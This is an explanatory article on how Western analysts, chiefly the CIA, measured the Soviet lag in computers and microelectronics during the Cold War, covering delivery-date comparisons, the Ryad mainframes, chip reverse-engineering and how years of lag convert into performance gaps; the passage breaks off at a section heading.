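# Western estimates of how far the Soviet Union lagged in computers and microelectronics

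## What it means to be years behind in technology

From the 1960s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials tried to measure how far it trailed the West in computers and in microelectronics, the building of electronic circuits on small silicon chips. They usually expressed the lag in years, meaning the time between the leader reaching a given level of technology and the follower reaching it. The lag mattered because the United States and its allies relied on better weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger forces, and those weapons increasingly needed computers.

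Two U.S. government documents from 1985 seemed to contradict each other about the Soviet lag. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment from March, predicted that the Soviets would fall further behind in computers for the rest of the decade. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public white paper from September, reported that the Soviets had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

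The CIA may have been involved in both. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy of the white paper with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. He noted that the paper did not identify the organisation that had prepared it, and added that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

The two documents largely agree about where things stood in 1985. In March the CIA put Soviet microprocessors four to six years behind, and in September the Defense Department gave the same figure for microelectronics as a whole. But the Defense Department was looking back over a decade in which the Soviets had bought and smuggled in Western chipmaking machinery, while the CIA was looking ahead, and at whole computers. These views are compatible, because a gap of about five years can be narrower than it used to be and still be about to grow. The white paper even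 warns that newer chips would take the Soviets longer to copy and that the gap might then widen.

### Who made the estimates and who used them

Most of the detailed work came from the CIA. Haines and Leggett (2001), in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991*, trace this to the agency's first years, when the State Department and the armed services claimed political and military analysis and left science, and increasingly economics, to the CIA. The agency founded an Office of Scientific Intelligence in 1948, and a 1951 agreement with the State Department made the CIA's economists responsible for research on the Soviet economy. In 1976 the agency merged its science and weapons analysts into the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, which wrote the March 1985 paper.

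A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gave the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, with a dissent where one of them disagreed. The Pentagon also made its own comparisons. CNN Money (1985) carried an interview with Don Fang, the Army colonel who compared American and Soviet technology for the department, and reported that the Soviets were catching up in six of the 20 basic technologies that the Pentagon thought most important militarily. From 1981 the Pentagon also published *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated report for the general public.

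The research organisation RAND told the Defense Department in 1973 that the computer gap had shrunk (Leese 2023, *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*). In 1976 a panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about the sale of individual machines and more about the spread of the know-how to make them. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reviewed trade with the communist countries. An advisory panel under McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, helped with the review. The CIA and the Defense and State Departments also helped, so the review was not wholly independent of the agencies whose estimates Congress might have wanted to check.

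Estimates of the Soviet lag could affect decisions most directly in export licensing. The United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on strategic goods through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. According to the OTA chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom began operating on 1 January 1950 with seven member countries and had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. It was not based on a treaty, and members had no legal obligation to follow its decisions, which had to be unanimous.

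CoCom kept three lists: munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods. The first two caused little argument. The industrial list held "dual-use" products, nominally civilian but with military potential, and computers were among the most frequent entries. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception, and delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests. The United States had requested 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978.

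Estimates of Soviet capability entered this process at two points. Every few years the members revised the lists, and American technical groups prepared for each revision by comparing, item by item, what Western, neutral and communist countries could manufacture. They also considered whether a buyer could extract the technology by taking the product apart. For individual exception requests, the working group in Washington that made the first recommendation got advice from the CIA, which also measured the lag that such sales might shorten.

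Defence planners wanted the estimates because they gave advance warning of future Soviet weapons. In the 1983 NIE, whose summary appears in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), the agencies estimated that a technology ready for use in a weapons programme typically needed another five to 12 years before the weapon entered service. Planners who knew the state of Soviet chips in 1983 could therefore make a fair guess at the electronics in Soviet missiles a decade later.

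Congress, meanwhile, was debating whether the United States was losing its lead through trade. It got some of its evidence directly from the CIA, whose report on Soviet purchases and thefts of technology fills most of *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), a background pack from the Congressional Research Service.

### The machines and the chips

The estimates covered computers of several sizes. A mainframe was a large machine that served a whole organisation, and IBM's models were the standard. A minicomputer was smaller and cheaper, and might run a laboratory or a production line. A microprocessor puts a computer's calculating and control circuits on one chip. The American company Intel produced the first in 1971.

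Memory chips were a convenient way for analysts to measure the lag. The standard type is DRAM, dynamic random-access memory, and manufacturers measure its capacity in bits, the ones and zeros of digital data. Each generation held four times as much as the one before, going from 16 kilobits (about 16,000 bits) to 64 and then 256. An analyst who knew which generation a Soviet factory was making could look up when American or Japanese factories had made the same one.

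Progress from one generation to the next depended largely on feature size, the width of the smallest line or shape a factory can form on a chip. Smaller features leave room for more components. In Time magazine, Carl Hammer of the computer company Sperry Univac judged the Soviets nearly equal to the Americans in designing and building computers, but badly held back by their chips. The magazine reported that American engineers could put 10,000 to 50,000 components on a chip, while Soviet engineers could put no more than 500 to 2,000.

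To make a chip, a manufacturer prepares a thin wafer of silicon, makes the masks that carry the circuit pattern, forms the circuits on the wafer, and then assembles and tests the finished chips. Many chips fail, and the share that work is called the yield. A low yield makes every good chip expensive. American firms gave the CIA's analysts similar accounts of how they had raised their yields, saying that very large production runs quickly exposed the steps that were spoiling chips. A country that made few chips had fewer chances to learn which steps were at fault.

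An analyst who writes that the Soviets "have" a chip may mean that it is in pilot production, where a plant turns out a few working units, or in serial production, where it makes them steadily and in quantity. Years can separate the two, so it matters which he means. Even a complete foreign factory did not guarantee serial production. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making an older kind of computer memory. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

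Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, drew a related distinction between technology and its products, defining technology as the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use them. A ministry that imports a Western computer has acquired the product but may be no closer to building one.

### Two ways to count the years

Suppose everyone agrees on the product and on the stage of production. The phrase "six years behind" can still answer either of two questions.

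One sense of being years behind is the backward-looking lag, or how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Analysts can measure it because both sides have already reached that level. The 1983 NIE used this measure when it placed Soviet military technology about five years behind, roughly level with the West of the mid-to-late 1970s.

The other question is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The answer, the forward-looking lag, is always a forecast. The American firm Cray delivered the first commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976. In 1985 the CIA thought that the Soviets would have their first supercomputer that year at the earliest. By that estimate, the forward-looking lag in 1976 was at least nine years, but nobody could have measured it at the time.

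Both numbers are lags in the sense given at the start, but the backward-looking lag measures the delay at the level of technology the follower has reached, and the forward-looking lag measures it at the level the leader has reached. If the follower reaches every level six years after the leader, both lags are six years. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one if the delay grows from one level to the next, and shorter if the delay shrinks.

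Suppose the leader's best computer is eight times as fast as the follower's, a gap of three doublings. If the leader has doubled its speed every two years, then six years ago it had a machine as fast as the follower's is now. If the follower doubles its speed only every three years, it will need nine years to match the leader's present machine. Both "six years behind" and "nine years behind" are correct. The follower would need only three years if it bought better factories and began to double its speed every year, and it would never match the leader's present machine if it stopped improving.

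When the follower reaches the leader's present level after those nine years, it will still be behind, because the leader will have advanced too. An analyst who looks back then will measure a lag of nine years, up from six. Later evidence can therefore test a forecast, since the forward-looking lag predicted today should equal the backward-looking lag measured when the follower reaches that level.

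The Soviet delay was not steady. According to Goodman's history, the first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM, was working in 1951, two years after the first such machine, the British EDSAC. But the M-220, a transistor version of an important Soviet computer, did not appear until late 1964, about six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States. A forecaster in the early 1950s who assumed that the two-year delay would hold would have underestimated the later one. Two pairs of machines are thin evidence, and other pairs would give other numbers, but Goodman also concludes more generally that the Soviets in this period built functional equivalents of selected Western products, machines that did the same job, at a slower rate than the West had built the originals.

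Forecasts could also depend on Western policy. In a declassified paper on computer exports, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might be able to make a computer suitable for economic data processing by 1975 if it could buy modern production equipment and know-how from the West. The machine would copy one that American industry had learned to produce in 1964, a lag of 11 years even with purchases from the West.

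In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, the physicist Janouch recounts a joke he heard in Moscow that involves the same confusion. Japanese experts come to assess Soviet electronics and tell their hosts how long catching up will take. They report that they had thought the Soviets were 15 or 20 years behind, but have now concluded that "it is forever".

### From years to performance

A licensing official cannot work out from a lag in years alone how powerful a machine the Soviets can already build. Export rules were based on performance. Leese recounts that in March 1974 the Nixon administration raised the processing rate above which a computer needed a special export licence. To convert between years and performance, an analyst has to know how fast the leader was improving.

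If the leader's performance doubles every T years, then over L years it doubles L/T times. A follower whose best machine matches the leader's of L years ago therefore faces a leader whose machines are better by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If a country is six years behind and performance doubles every two years, the leader has had three doublings since it was at the follower's current level, so its machines are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as powerful. If performance doubles every three years, the same lag is only two doublings, and the leader's machines are 4 times as powerful.

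| Lag | Leader's advantage if performance doubles every 2 years | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 years | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10 years | 32 times | 10 times |
| 12 years | 64 times | 16 times |

Small changes in a long lag therefore matter a good deal. The U.S. Department of Defense described the lag as narrowing from 10 to 12 years down to four to six. At a two-year doubling time, that would have reduced the Western advantage from a factor of 32–64 to a factor of 4–8. The advantage can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the leader goes from doubling every three years to doubling every two, a follower that stays six years behind will eventually be behind by a factor of 8 instead of 4.

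A performance gap can also be converted into a number of years, but the result depends on the doubling time, T. According to the component counts in *Time*, American chips had 20 to 25 times as many components as Soviet chips. That is a lag of about nine years if the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, or about four and a half years if it doubles every year.

The estimated lag also depends on what the analyst measures. Memory capacity, processor speed and disk storage improved at different rates, so a six-year lag in one is not equivalent to a six-year lag in another. No single measure describes a whole computer. The CIA cautioned its readers that operations per second, the most common measure of speed, was an oversimplification, because a computer's performance depends on many factors, especially the job it is doing.

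## Lags measured from dates of first delivery

No single measure of performance describes a whole computer, so the CIA's analysts usually compared dates instead. They found an American product and a Soviet one that did the same job and counted the years between them. *Soviet Computer Technology*, the CIA's assessment of March 1985, applied this method to most kinds of computer equipment and estimated lags of three to 18 years.

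The analysts wrote that they had based their estimates on the first delivery dates of functionally equivalent American and Soviet civilian products. A first delivery date is the year a product first reached a customer, and a functional equivalent did not have to be an exact copy. The analysts had to use a good deal of judgment in applying both terms.

### From a catalogue entry to a number of years

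The analysts began by listing what the Soviets made, and much of their evidence was open to anyone who read Russian. They found more than 100 types of memory chip in Soviet catalogues and technical literature. Export brochures listed speeds and memory sizes. Western visitors saw new models at trade fairs, though not always working ones. The 1983 exhibits included a scale model of the ES-1036 mainframe at Budapest and a non-working Nairi-41 minicomputer at Leipzig. *Small Computers and Their Application* (Naumov, 1980) described two Soviet minicomputers, the SM-3 and SM-4. Its Moscow publisher printed 34,000 copies, and US government translators put excerpts into English.

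Émigrés, Soviet officials and scientists at conferences supplied more dates. The CIA removed passages from the 1985 paper before releasing it in 2010, so outsiders often cannot tell where a date came from.

The analysts next found an American counterpart for each Soviet product. This was easier because many Soviet microprocessors, and probably most, were modeled on American designs. The analysts then subtracted the American date from the Soviet one. They dated Intel's 8080A microprocessor to 1973 and the K580, a close Soviet copy, to 1978, which gave a lag of five years.

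The CIA charted nine such pairs of microprocessors. The lag was three years for one pair, four years for three, five years for one, six years for two and seven years for two. The paper's overall figure for microprocessors, four to six years, covers six of the nine. The analysts had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, so more than half were left off the chart. The K587, for instance, was a Soviet design with no American original.

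The table below gives the lag in each field and the event the analysts used to date the Soviet side of the comparison. Ryad was the Soviet bloc's family of mainframes, modeled on IBM's System/360 and later its System/370. Disks and tapes hold data outside a computer's main memory. Before chips replaced them, main memory usually consisted of magnetic cores, tiny rings that each store one bit.

| Field | Soviet lag in years | What the Soviet date recorded |
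|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 | First production |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 | Earliest reference the analysts had |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 | First installation |
| Magnetic cores | About 5 | Production of rings of a given size |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 | First delivery |
| Large software systems | 5–10 | No dated pairs, only an overall judgement |
| High-performance disks | About 10 | First delivery, or an announcement |
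| Magnetic tape | 18 | Best equipment available in 1984 |

Only some of these dates are first deliveries. For microprocessors, the analysts used the earliest reference they found to each chip. The estimated lag was therefore too short if a Soviet journal described a chip before any factory could make it, and too long if a factory was already making the chip before the analysts found a mention of it. They believed that all 20 types were in at least limited production by 1984, but that does not establish when production of each one started.

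A reference could also be wrong about what the product was. Soviet literature from 1977 described the K555 as a microprocessor, but a 1984 Soviet catalogue equated it with a family of Texas Instruments chips that included no microprocessor. The analysts kept the K555 on their list but noted their doubt.

For magnetic cores, they compared the years in which each country produced rings of a given diameter, because smaller rings let a manufacturer fit more data into the same area. This measurement is cleaner because it doesn't require matching products, but it covers a technology that the Americans were abandoning in favour of chips.

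The estimated lag could depend as much on the choice of event as on the choice of product. The Soviets announced the ES-1036 in November 1981, exhibited the scale model in spring 1983 and had the computer in production by 1984. Analysts who agreed on these dates could therefore report lags for it that differed by up to three years.

Sources disagree on when the Soviet computer industry began. Goodman dates the first serial production of a Soviet computer, the Strela, to 1953. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) dates the start of Soviet production to 1955, at least three years after the American start. Using Goodman's date would shorten that lag by two years.

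### Choosing the American counterpart

The estimated lag could depend on which American model analysts matched with a Soviet machine. The SM-4 minicomputer, for example, could run unmodified programs written for the PDP-11, a family of minicomputers from the American firm DEC (Digital Equipment Corporation). But DEC sold many models of the PDP-11, and the analysts had to decide which one the SM-4 copied. The CIA charted a lag of five years if it copied the PDP-11/40 and four if it copied the PDP-11/34A.

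Neither software compatibility nor memory size shows which PDP-11 model the SM-4 was based on. Filinov, in *Mini-computers SM. Detailed review*, places the SM-4 in a line of Soviet machines running from the M-400 to the SM-1420, designed so that software would carry over from one to the next. This identifies only the PDP-11 family as the model. The SM-4 and both DEC machines also had the same maximum memory, 248 kilobytes.

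In a footnote, the analysts explained that the SM-4 had been a copy of the PDP-11/34A since at least the early 1980s, and that the original SM-4 might have been a copy of the PDP-11/40. The name therefore probably covered two versions with different Soviet dates. DEC's release dates support this reading, because the PDP-11/34 came out at least three years after the PDP-11/40. If the analysts had used a single date for the SM-4, the two lags would have differed by at least three years instead of one.

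The match could therefore change both dates used to calculate the lag. If the original SM-4 had copied the newer DEC design, its lag on first appearance would have been at most two years, not five.

Estimates for the SM-4's successor, the SM-1420, differ even more. The CIA, which also called it the SM-5, thought it might be a copy of the PDP-11/44 without the cache (a small, fast working memory), which gave a lag of three years. Wikipedia's *SM-1420* names the PDP-11/45 as the closest Western counterpart and gives a lag of 11 years. The PDP-11/45 was much older than the PDP-11/44, despite its higher number. All three machines belonged to the same compatible line, so an analyst concerned only with what software the SM-1420 could run might defend either match.

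Goodman describes a similar problem from the 1960s. The Ural-10 series, the first Soviet attempt at a family of computers in which the larger models could run the smaller ones' programs, appeared in 1964–65. IBM's System/360, which had the same aim, appeared at essentially the same time, so comparing the two shows no lag. But Goodman argues that the real counterpart was IBM's 1400 series, which was technically much closer to the Ural machines and had appeared in quantity in 1960–61, making the lag about four years. His match seems the better one, but he could make it only because he knew the machines well enough to look past their makers' aims.

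A follower can also shorten its apparent lag by copying a late variant of an old product. The CIA's first references to Soviet copies of three Intel microprocessors, the 8085, the 8086 and the 8088, all dated from 1983. The lags were seven, six and four years, and they differed only because Intel had released the originals in different years. The 8088 was a cheaper version of the 8086 that ran the same programs, so the Soviet copy of it was not evidence of better factories than the copy of the 8086, despite the shorter lag.

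The analysts also had to decide whether to measure the lag of the Soviet Union alone or of the whole Soviet bloc. The Soviets announced a 200-megabyte disk drive about ten years after IBM's comparable model, which matches the CIA's figure of ten years for high-performance disks. But Bulgaria had begun low-volume production of a comparable drive about four years before the Soviet announcement, so the bloc's lag was about six years. The ten-year figure better reflects what Soviet industry could make, but the Soviets could buy Bulgarian drives, so six years is a better estimate for the equipment they could get.

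### American products without a Soviet copy

Analysts needed two dates to calculate a lag by subtraction, but they had only one if the Soviets had not yet made an equivalent.

Supercomputers were the clearest case. By November 1984, when the CIA's analysts stopped collecting information, the Soviets still had no machine comparable to the Cray-1, first delivered in 1976. The lag was therefore at least eight years and still growing.

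The most likely candidate was the Elbrus-2, under development at a Moscow institute. According to Soviet literature, it would perform more than 100 million operations per second. But a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced one, and the analysts suspected that its designer was still removing faults from the Elbrus-1.

A less powerful Soviet machine, the Elbrus-1, would give a completed lag of about nine years. The Soviets had been building it since about 1979, and its structure was similar to that of the Burroughs B-6700, an American computer first delivered in 1970. But the CIA did not consider the Elbrus-1 a supercomputer, and Goodman thought the Soviets had patterned it on a different Burroughs machine, the B7700.

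If analysts leave out products that the Soviets have not yet copied, the average lag they calculate will usually be too short. Suppose the Soviets have copied three American products after four, five and six years, and have still not copied a fourth after eight. The three completed lags average five years. The fourth lag will be at least eight years, so the average for all four products will be at least 5.75 years, and this minimum will rise until the fourth copy appears.

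The CIA's estimate of four to six years for minicomputers applied only to 16-bit machines, which handle data 16 bits at a time. DEC had introduced a more powerful 32-bit minicomputer, the VAX, in 1978. The CIA's analysts expected the first Soviet equivalent by the end of 1985, a lag of about seven years. They could not rule out that one already existed, because a Soviet official had said that the electronics ministry had made "exact replicas of the DEC minicomputers", and they could not tell whether he meant the PDP-11 or the VAX.

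Software had similar gaps. In 1984 the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system programs that IBM had released before 1978, which suggests a lag of six or seven years. The most notable exception was MVS, an operating system for large mainframes that IBM had released in 1974. By that standard the lag was already ten years. This may be partly why the CIA's estimate for large software systems ranged from five to ten years, though the analysts did not explain how they arrived at it.

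Grouping computers into families could also hide delays to the most difficult machines. The Soviets had planned the ES-1060 as the most powerful model in the first Ryad family, but its circuits overheated and it fell behind schedule. The CIA counted it in the second family, so its delay did not lengthen the measured lag for the first.

The CIA estimated that customers first received the second family's ES-1035 in 1977 and its much faster ES-1065 only in 1982. A lag measured from a family's first model is therefore a poor guide to when its fastest model arrived. IBM also released its models over several years, so the fairest comparison would have matched Soviet and IBM models one by one.

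### The age of the best equipment

The 18-year lag in magnetic tape came from a different calculation. The best tape drives in the Soviet bloc stored 1,600 bits per inch of tape, and IBM had first released comparable equipment in 1966. The CIA subtracted 1966 from 1984, then the current year, rather than from the year a Soviet-bloc factory first delivered such a drive. If that delivery took place in 1976, say, the lag between first deliveries was ten years, and both figures would be correct.

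The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had what the follower has now. It equals the gap between first deliveries only on the day the follower delivers a new product. It then grows by a year every year until the follower delivers something better, when it falls again. The first-delivery method therefore measures the lag only at its low points.

The Ryads show how much the lag could change between the introduction of one family of computers and the next. IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965, and serial production of the first Ryads began seven to eight years later, in late 1972. In early 1977, shortly before the second Ryad family appeared, the first family's basic design was that of a 12-year-old IBM product. The second family's first computers reduced the lag to about seven years, because they were equivalent to System/370 machines that IBM had delivered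 from about 1970.

So the CIA's figure of seven to eight years described the mainframe lag at its shortest. For much of the 1970s, the newest Ryad available to a Soviet organisation would have had a design nine to 11 years old. Improved versions of the first family, released in 1976, offset this somewhat by being faster, but they kept the older IBM design.

In 1973, American users got magnetic tape drives that stored 6,250 bits per inch. The Soviet bloc still had no equivalent in 1984, so this lag, too, was still growing after 11 years.

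### Civilian machines and published speeds

The American government worried most about military computers, but analysts compared civilian ones, because those were what the Soviets advertised, exhibited and wrote about. The CIA believed civilian products were a good indication of what the Soviets could do in general-purpose military computing.

It had some evidence for this. In 1977 the Soviets were building a version of a civilian minicomputer, the Nairi-4, with gold contacts for military use. The analysts also had a report that the civilian and military versions of the Elbrus would differ only in how the makers tested them.

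The civilian machines, however, were only part of what the Soviet industry made. Goodman observed in 1979 that known Ryad production used only a fraction of the country's capacity, and that much of the rest was secret. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reported that the military had first choice of good chips when they were scarce. By 1971 the CIA had located about 1,220 Soviet computer installations but could link only 22 of them to military organisations, a share it thought was probably too low because of secrecy. If the best Soviet computers were kept secret, the published lags were too long.

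Civilian delivery dates could also understate the lag in military equipment in service. Soviet weapons designers tended to be conservative, and in 1985 the CIA had no information that a Soviet microprocessor was in any specific weapon. Comparing civilian dates could not show whether they overstated or understated the military lag overall.

Published speeds were another source of error, because analysts deciding which American machine was equivalent to a Soviet one would compare how fast the two ran. Soviet publications often credited the SM-4 with 800,000 operations per second. The CIA found a figure of 215,000 elsewhere in the Soviet literature and considered it more realistic. The higher figure is 3.7 times the lower one. If American minicomputers doubled in speed every two years, an analyst who believed the higher figure would match the SM-4 to an American machine nearly four years newer,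 and would report a lag nearly four years shorter.

The analysts tried to correct for this problem. For the PS-2000, a computer with many small processors, they set aside the extraordinary speeds claimed in the Soviet press. They relied instead on a Soviet article that reported only that the machine had halved the computing time for one modelling problem.

A brochure listed the speed of the ten-processor Elbrus-1 as 12 million operations per second. But the analysts' informant knew of only one Elbrus-1 with two processors, and all the others had one. The same brochure listed the single-processor speed as 1.5 million operations per second, which the CIA also thought optimistic. The analysts warned that nobody had confirmed the published specifications of the second Ryad family by direct access to a machine.

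### The CIA's lags in the 1970s

In an earlier, simpler estimate, the CIA judged in July 1971 that Soviet equipment design was "at least a design generation behind" that of the United States. The main component of first-generation computers was the vacuum tube, followed by the transistor in the second generation and the integrated circuit, or chip, in the third. All the digital computers the Soviets were producing in 1971 used transistors, while most modern American machines used integrated circuits.

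The 1971 memorandum did not say how many years a generation lasted. Goodman dates the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States to 1958 and the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits to late 1965. By those dates, an American generation lasted about seven years, so "at least a generation" meant a lag of about seven years or more.

Components are also an imperfect guide to what a computer can do. The Minsk-22, which the CIA thought was probably the most important computer the Soviets had produced, used transistors, but in some ways it resembled the IBM 704, a vacuum-tube machine of the mid-1950s. It was one generation behind in its components but may have been closer to two behind in the work it could do.

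According to the memorandum, mass production, training, maintenance and software were also worse problems for the Soviets than design. In the same memorandum, the CIA expected an 11-year lag for a Soviet data-processing computer in 1975, which reflects the difficulty of getting a design into production.

In its September 1977 study of the Ryad programme, the CIA gave a figure of about ten years for three different lags. It put the technological level of computing in Soviet military and industrial operations "roughly 10 years behind", wrote that production of the Ryads had begun nearly ten years after production of comparable Western equipment, and concluded that Soviet mastery of the computer was approximately ten years behind the West.

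Only the claim about production can be compared directly with the 1985 paper, which gave the same computers a lag of seven to eight years. The 1977 study dated serial production to late 1972, so the first-delivery method should have produced the lower figure there too. Counting from IBM's announcement of the System/360 in 1964 to the exhibition of the Ryads in Moscow in May 1973 gives nine years. But the CIA did not say in 1977 which Western product or date it had in mind, so nobody can reconstruct the calculation from the study alone.

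The other two claims also covered how well the computers worked and how well people used them, and on these measures there were good reasons for a longer lag. The Soviets had planned the ES-1030 to perform 100,000 operations per second with a memory of 512,000 characters. The machines they delivered performed 60,000 to 70,000 operations per second and typically had 128,000 characters of memory. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories reached the original specification only with the improved models of 1976. If the analysts had waited for those models before calling the Ryads equivalent to the System/360, they would have measured a lag of about 11 years.

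The 1985 paper left such shortcomings out of its main figures but estimated their effect separately. Allowing for quantity, quality and value for money added about four years to the mainframe lag, bringing it to 11 to 12 years. The drop in the estimated lag from ten years in 1977 to seven or eight in 1985 is not evidence that the Soviets were catching up, because different CIA offices wrote the two papers and counted different things.

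The lag also varied by technology, which the single figure of ten years obscured. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, Time reported that Western experts put Soviet computer development three to ten years behind, depending on the technology. That is close to the range the CIA found in 1985, if magnetic tape is excluded.

Tape units allow a closer comparison over time, because both CIA papers measured how far the available equipment was behind the Western state of the art. In 1977 the CIA put Soviet tape units about ten years behind. In 1984 it put those of the Soviet bloc as a whole 18 years behind. The lag had grown by about eight years in seven, as it would if the units had not improved at all.

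## Lags inferred from examining Soviet machines and chips

Analysts could learn little from a Soviet computer's delivery date about how the factory made it or which parts the designers had copied. They could learn more from manuals and circuit diagrams, and more still if they obtained the equipment.

American intelligence had done this kind of work since at least the Korean War, when it studied captured Soviet weapons and electronics. Sinkov's *Soviet Science and Technology*, written in 1954–55 and later published in the National Security Agency's technical journal, listed what engineers could learn from such equipment. They could identify the materials, judge whether the design suited mass production and check whether parts from one unit fitted another. Sometimes they could also estimate how many units the Soviets had made and identify the plant. Sinkov thought these findings allowed objective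 judgments, but warned that samples were few and might be several years old.

The CIA's secret study *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (June 1980) applied the same approach to mainframes. Its analysts put Soviet mainframes about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s, in line with the delivery dates, and expected the gap to widen. They also looked inside the computers and found that some features were only a couple of years behind and others nearly a decade.

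### What the Ryads took from IBM

A computer's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can carry out. The first Ryads had the same instruction set as IBM's System/360 and stored data in the same format. Most of them, like most of IBM's models, used a microprogram to carry out each instruction as a stored sequence of smaller steps. Two computers can have the same instruction set but different microprograms.

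To see how far the copying went, the analysts compared how long each machine took to add, to multiply, and to complete one step of its microprogram and one memory cycle (the shortest interval between one use of the main memory and the next). No Ryad exactly matched any IBM model in its arithmetic and memory timings. The differences suggested that the Ryads used other methods of arithmetic, so their internal logic was probably not a direct copy.

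Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called the Ryad family "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. That fairly describes what a programmer would have seen, but the circuits were different. IBM built the System/360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separately made components in one package, whereas the Ryads used chips with all their components on a single piece of silicon.

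This newer technology made copying harder. The CIA had some evidence that the designers of the ES-1020, one of the smaller Ryads, had tried to use IBM's microprograms directly. IBM had written them for circuits that ran at different speeds, so they were practically useless on a Ryad. The analysts thought this might explain why the first ES-1020s failed. The Soviets then had to write their own microprograms for each model.

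Analysts could also tell from timings when a new component had brought little improvement. The East German ES-1055 was the first computer in the second Ryad family to use memory chips instead of magnetic cores. A memory cycle took 1.25 to 2 microseconds (millionths of a second) in the first family, and the CIA later listed 1.14 microseconds for the ES-1055. An analyst with only a catalogue might have counted the switch to chips as a large advance. The 1980 study concluded that the East Germans had been more interested in adding features from IBM's System/370 than in raising speed.

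### Running IBM's software on a Ryad

Compatibility tests gave more direct evidence. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on an East German ES-1040 and handled application programs without problems. But Hungarians tried and failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020. The CIA took this as a sign that the ES-1020 did not fully duplicate IBM's logic.

The successful operating system test is stronger evidence than the failure of a single program. An operating system uses most of a computer's functions, so it is unlikely to run properly unless the machine behaves almost exactly like the original. A single program can fail for many reasons, including a fault in one particular machine.

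Neither test gives a lag in years. Compatibility is also a poor guide to how closely the designers copied the hardware. The ES-1040 ran IBM's software, but the analysts could not trace its instruction logic to any Western computer of similar speed. It could fetch instructions early and queue up to six. No single IBM model had all its features, and it was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM counterpart, the 360/50.

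The designers of the Soviet SM-1 and SM-2 minicomputers followed a Hewlett-Packard model, but the machines could not run Hewlett-Packard's software. In 1985 the CIA called them "unusual examples of Soviet plagiarism".

Even where the hardware was compatible, using IBM's software took years of work. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc had needed about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had needed to write them. The CIA could see from Soviet manuals how closely the programmers had followed the originals, because the commands and system messages were still in English, and some operators had to work with a dictionary.

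### Design ideas and engineering

The Soviets often adopted a Western design idea within a few years, but took much longer to build it well. In the ES-1033 of 1974–75, the main parts of the processor communicated over a single shared channel (a bus). Western manufacturers had begun using this layout in small and medium-sized mainframes only a couple of years before. Soviet specialists also studied the System/360's software thoroughly within a year or two of IBM delivering it.

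The lag was longer for components. IBM began using chips for the System/370's main memory in 1971. The CIA expected the Soviet models of the second Ryad family to get them in late 1980 at the earliest, a lag of at least nine years.

Analysts could not judge Soviet engineering from a list of features. The ES-1050, the most powerful Soviet model in the first family, was much slower than any American computer that used emitter-coupled logic, a type of circuit that is very fast but runs hot. Yet the ES-1050 used the same type of circuit, and its design looked advanced. Its circuit boards had 12 layers of wiring, while American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of such chips. Some of the machines barely worked, or stood idle for long periods after installation.

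The analysts thought the Soviets had probably chosen these circuits because they could not make the more common type, transistor-transistor logic (TTL), run fast enough. They also suspected that the many Western articles praising multilayer boards had misled the designers. The Soviets may not have known that American firms had become less keen on these boards after finding that every extra layer raised the number of faulty ones.

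### A circuit board and a chip

The study's best physical evidence was a circuit board from an ES-1040. It held about 68 chips and had six layers, with copper lines about a quarter of a millimetre wide, which was good by Western standards in 1980. The design did not seem to come from any Western board, and the connector was as well made as some of the best American ones.

The board gave no sign of a long lag in this kind of work. But it was denser than the computer needed, which would have made it expensive and hard to produce without faults. The analysts wondered whether the East German engineers had simply wanted an elegant design.

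For chips, the analysts did estimate the lag in years. The Ryads used the Soviet 155 series of TTL chips, counterparts of the Texas Instruments 7400 series. Early descriptions of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 contained circuit diagrams identical to the American ones. Later versions of the Soviet chips had an extra transistor in each circuit.

The extra transistor solved a problem with one of the chip's output transistors, which tended to saturate and so was slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold only to the parts of the silicon that needed it. That required precise masking, which controls which areas of the chip are treated, and precise diffusion, which spreads small amounts of another substance into the silicon. The Soviets seemed to have used the extra transistor because they could not do this. It brought their chips up to about the speed of the basic American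 version, but a Texas Instruments version with an extra transistor ran almost twice as fast.

The CIA concluded that Soviet masking and diffusion were similar to US masking and diffusion five to seven years earlier, in about 1973–75. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a circuit diagram does not show how precisely a factory can work. The analysts also noted that at least one American competitor, perhaps Sylvania, had once used a similar circuit, and that the Soviets might have adapted that design. In that case, the extra transistor would be better evidence of which chip the Soviets had copied than of what their factories could do.

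### Whether the samples were typical

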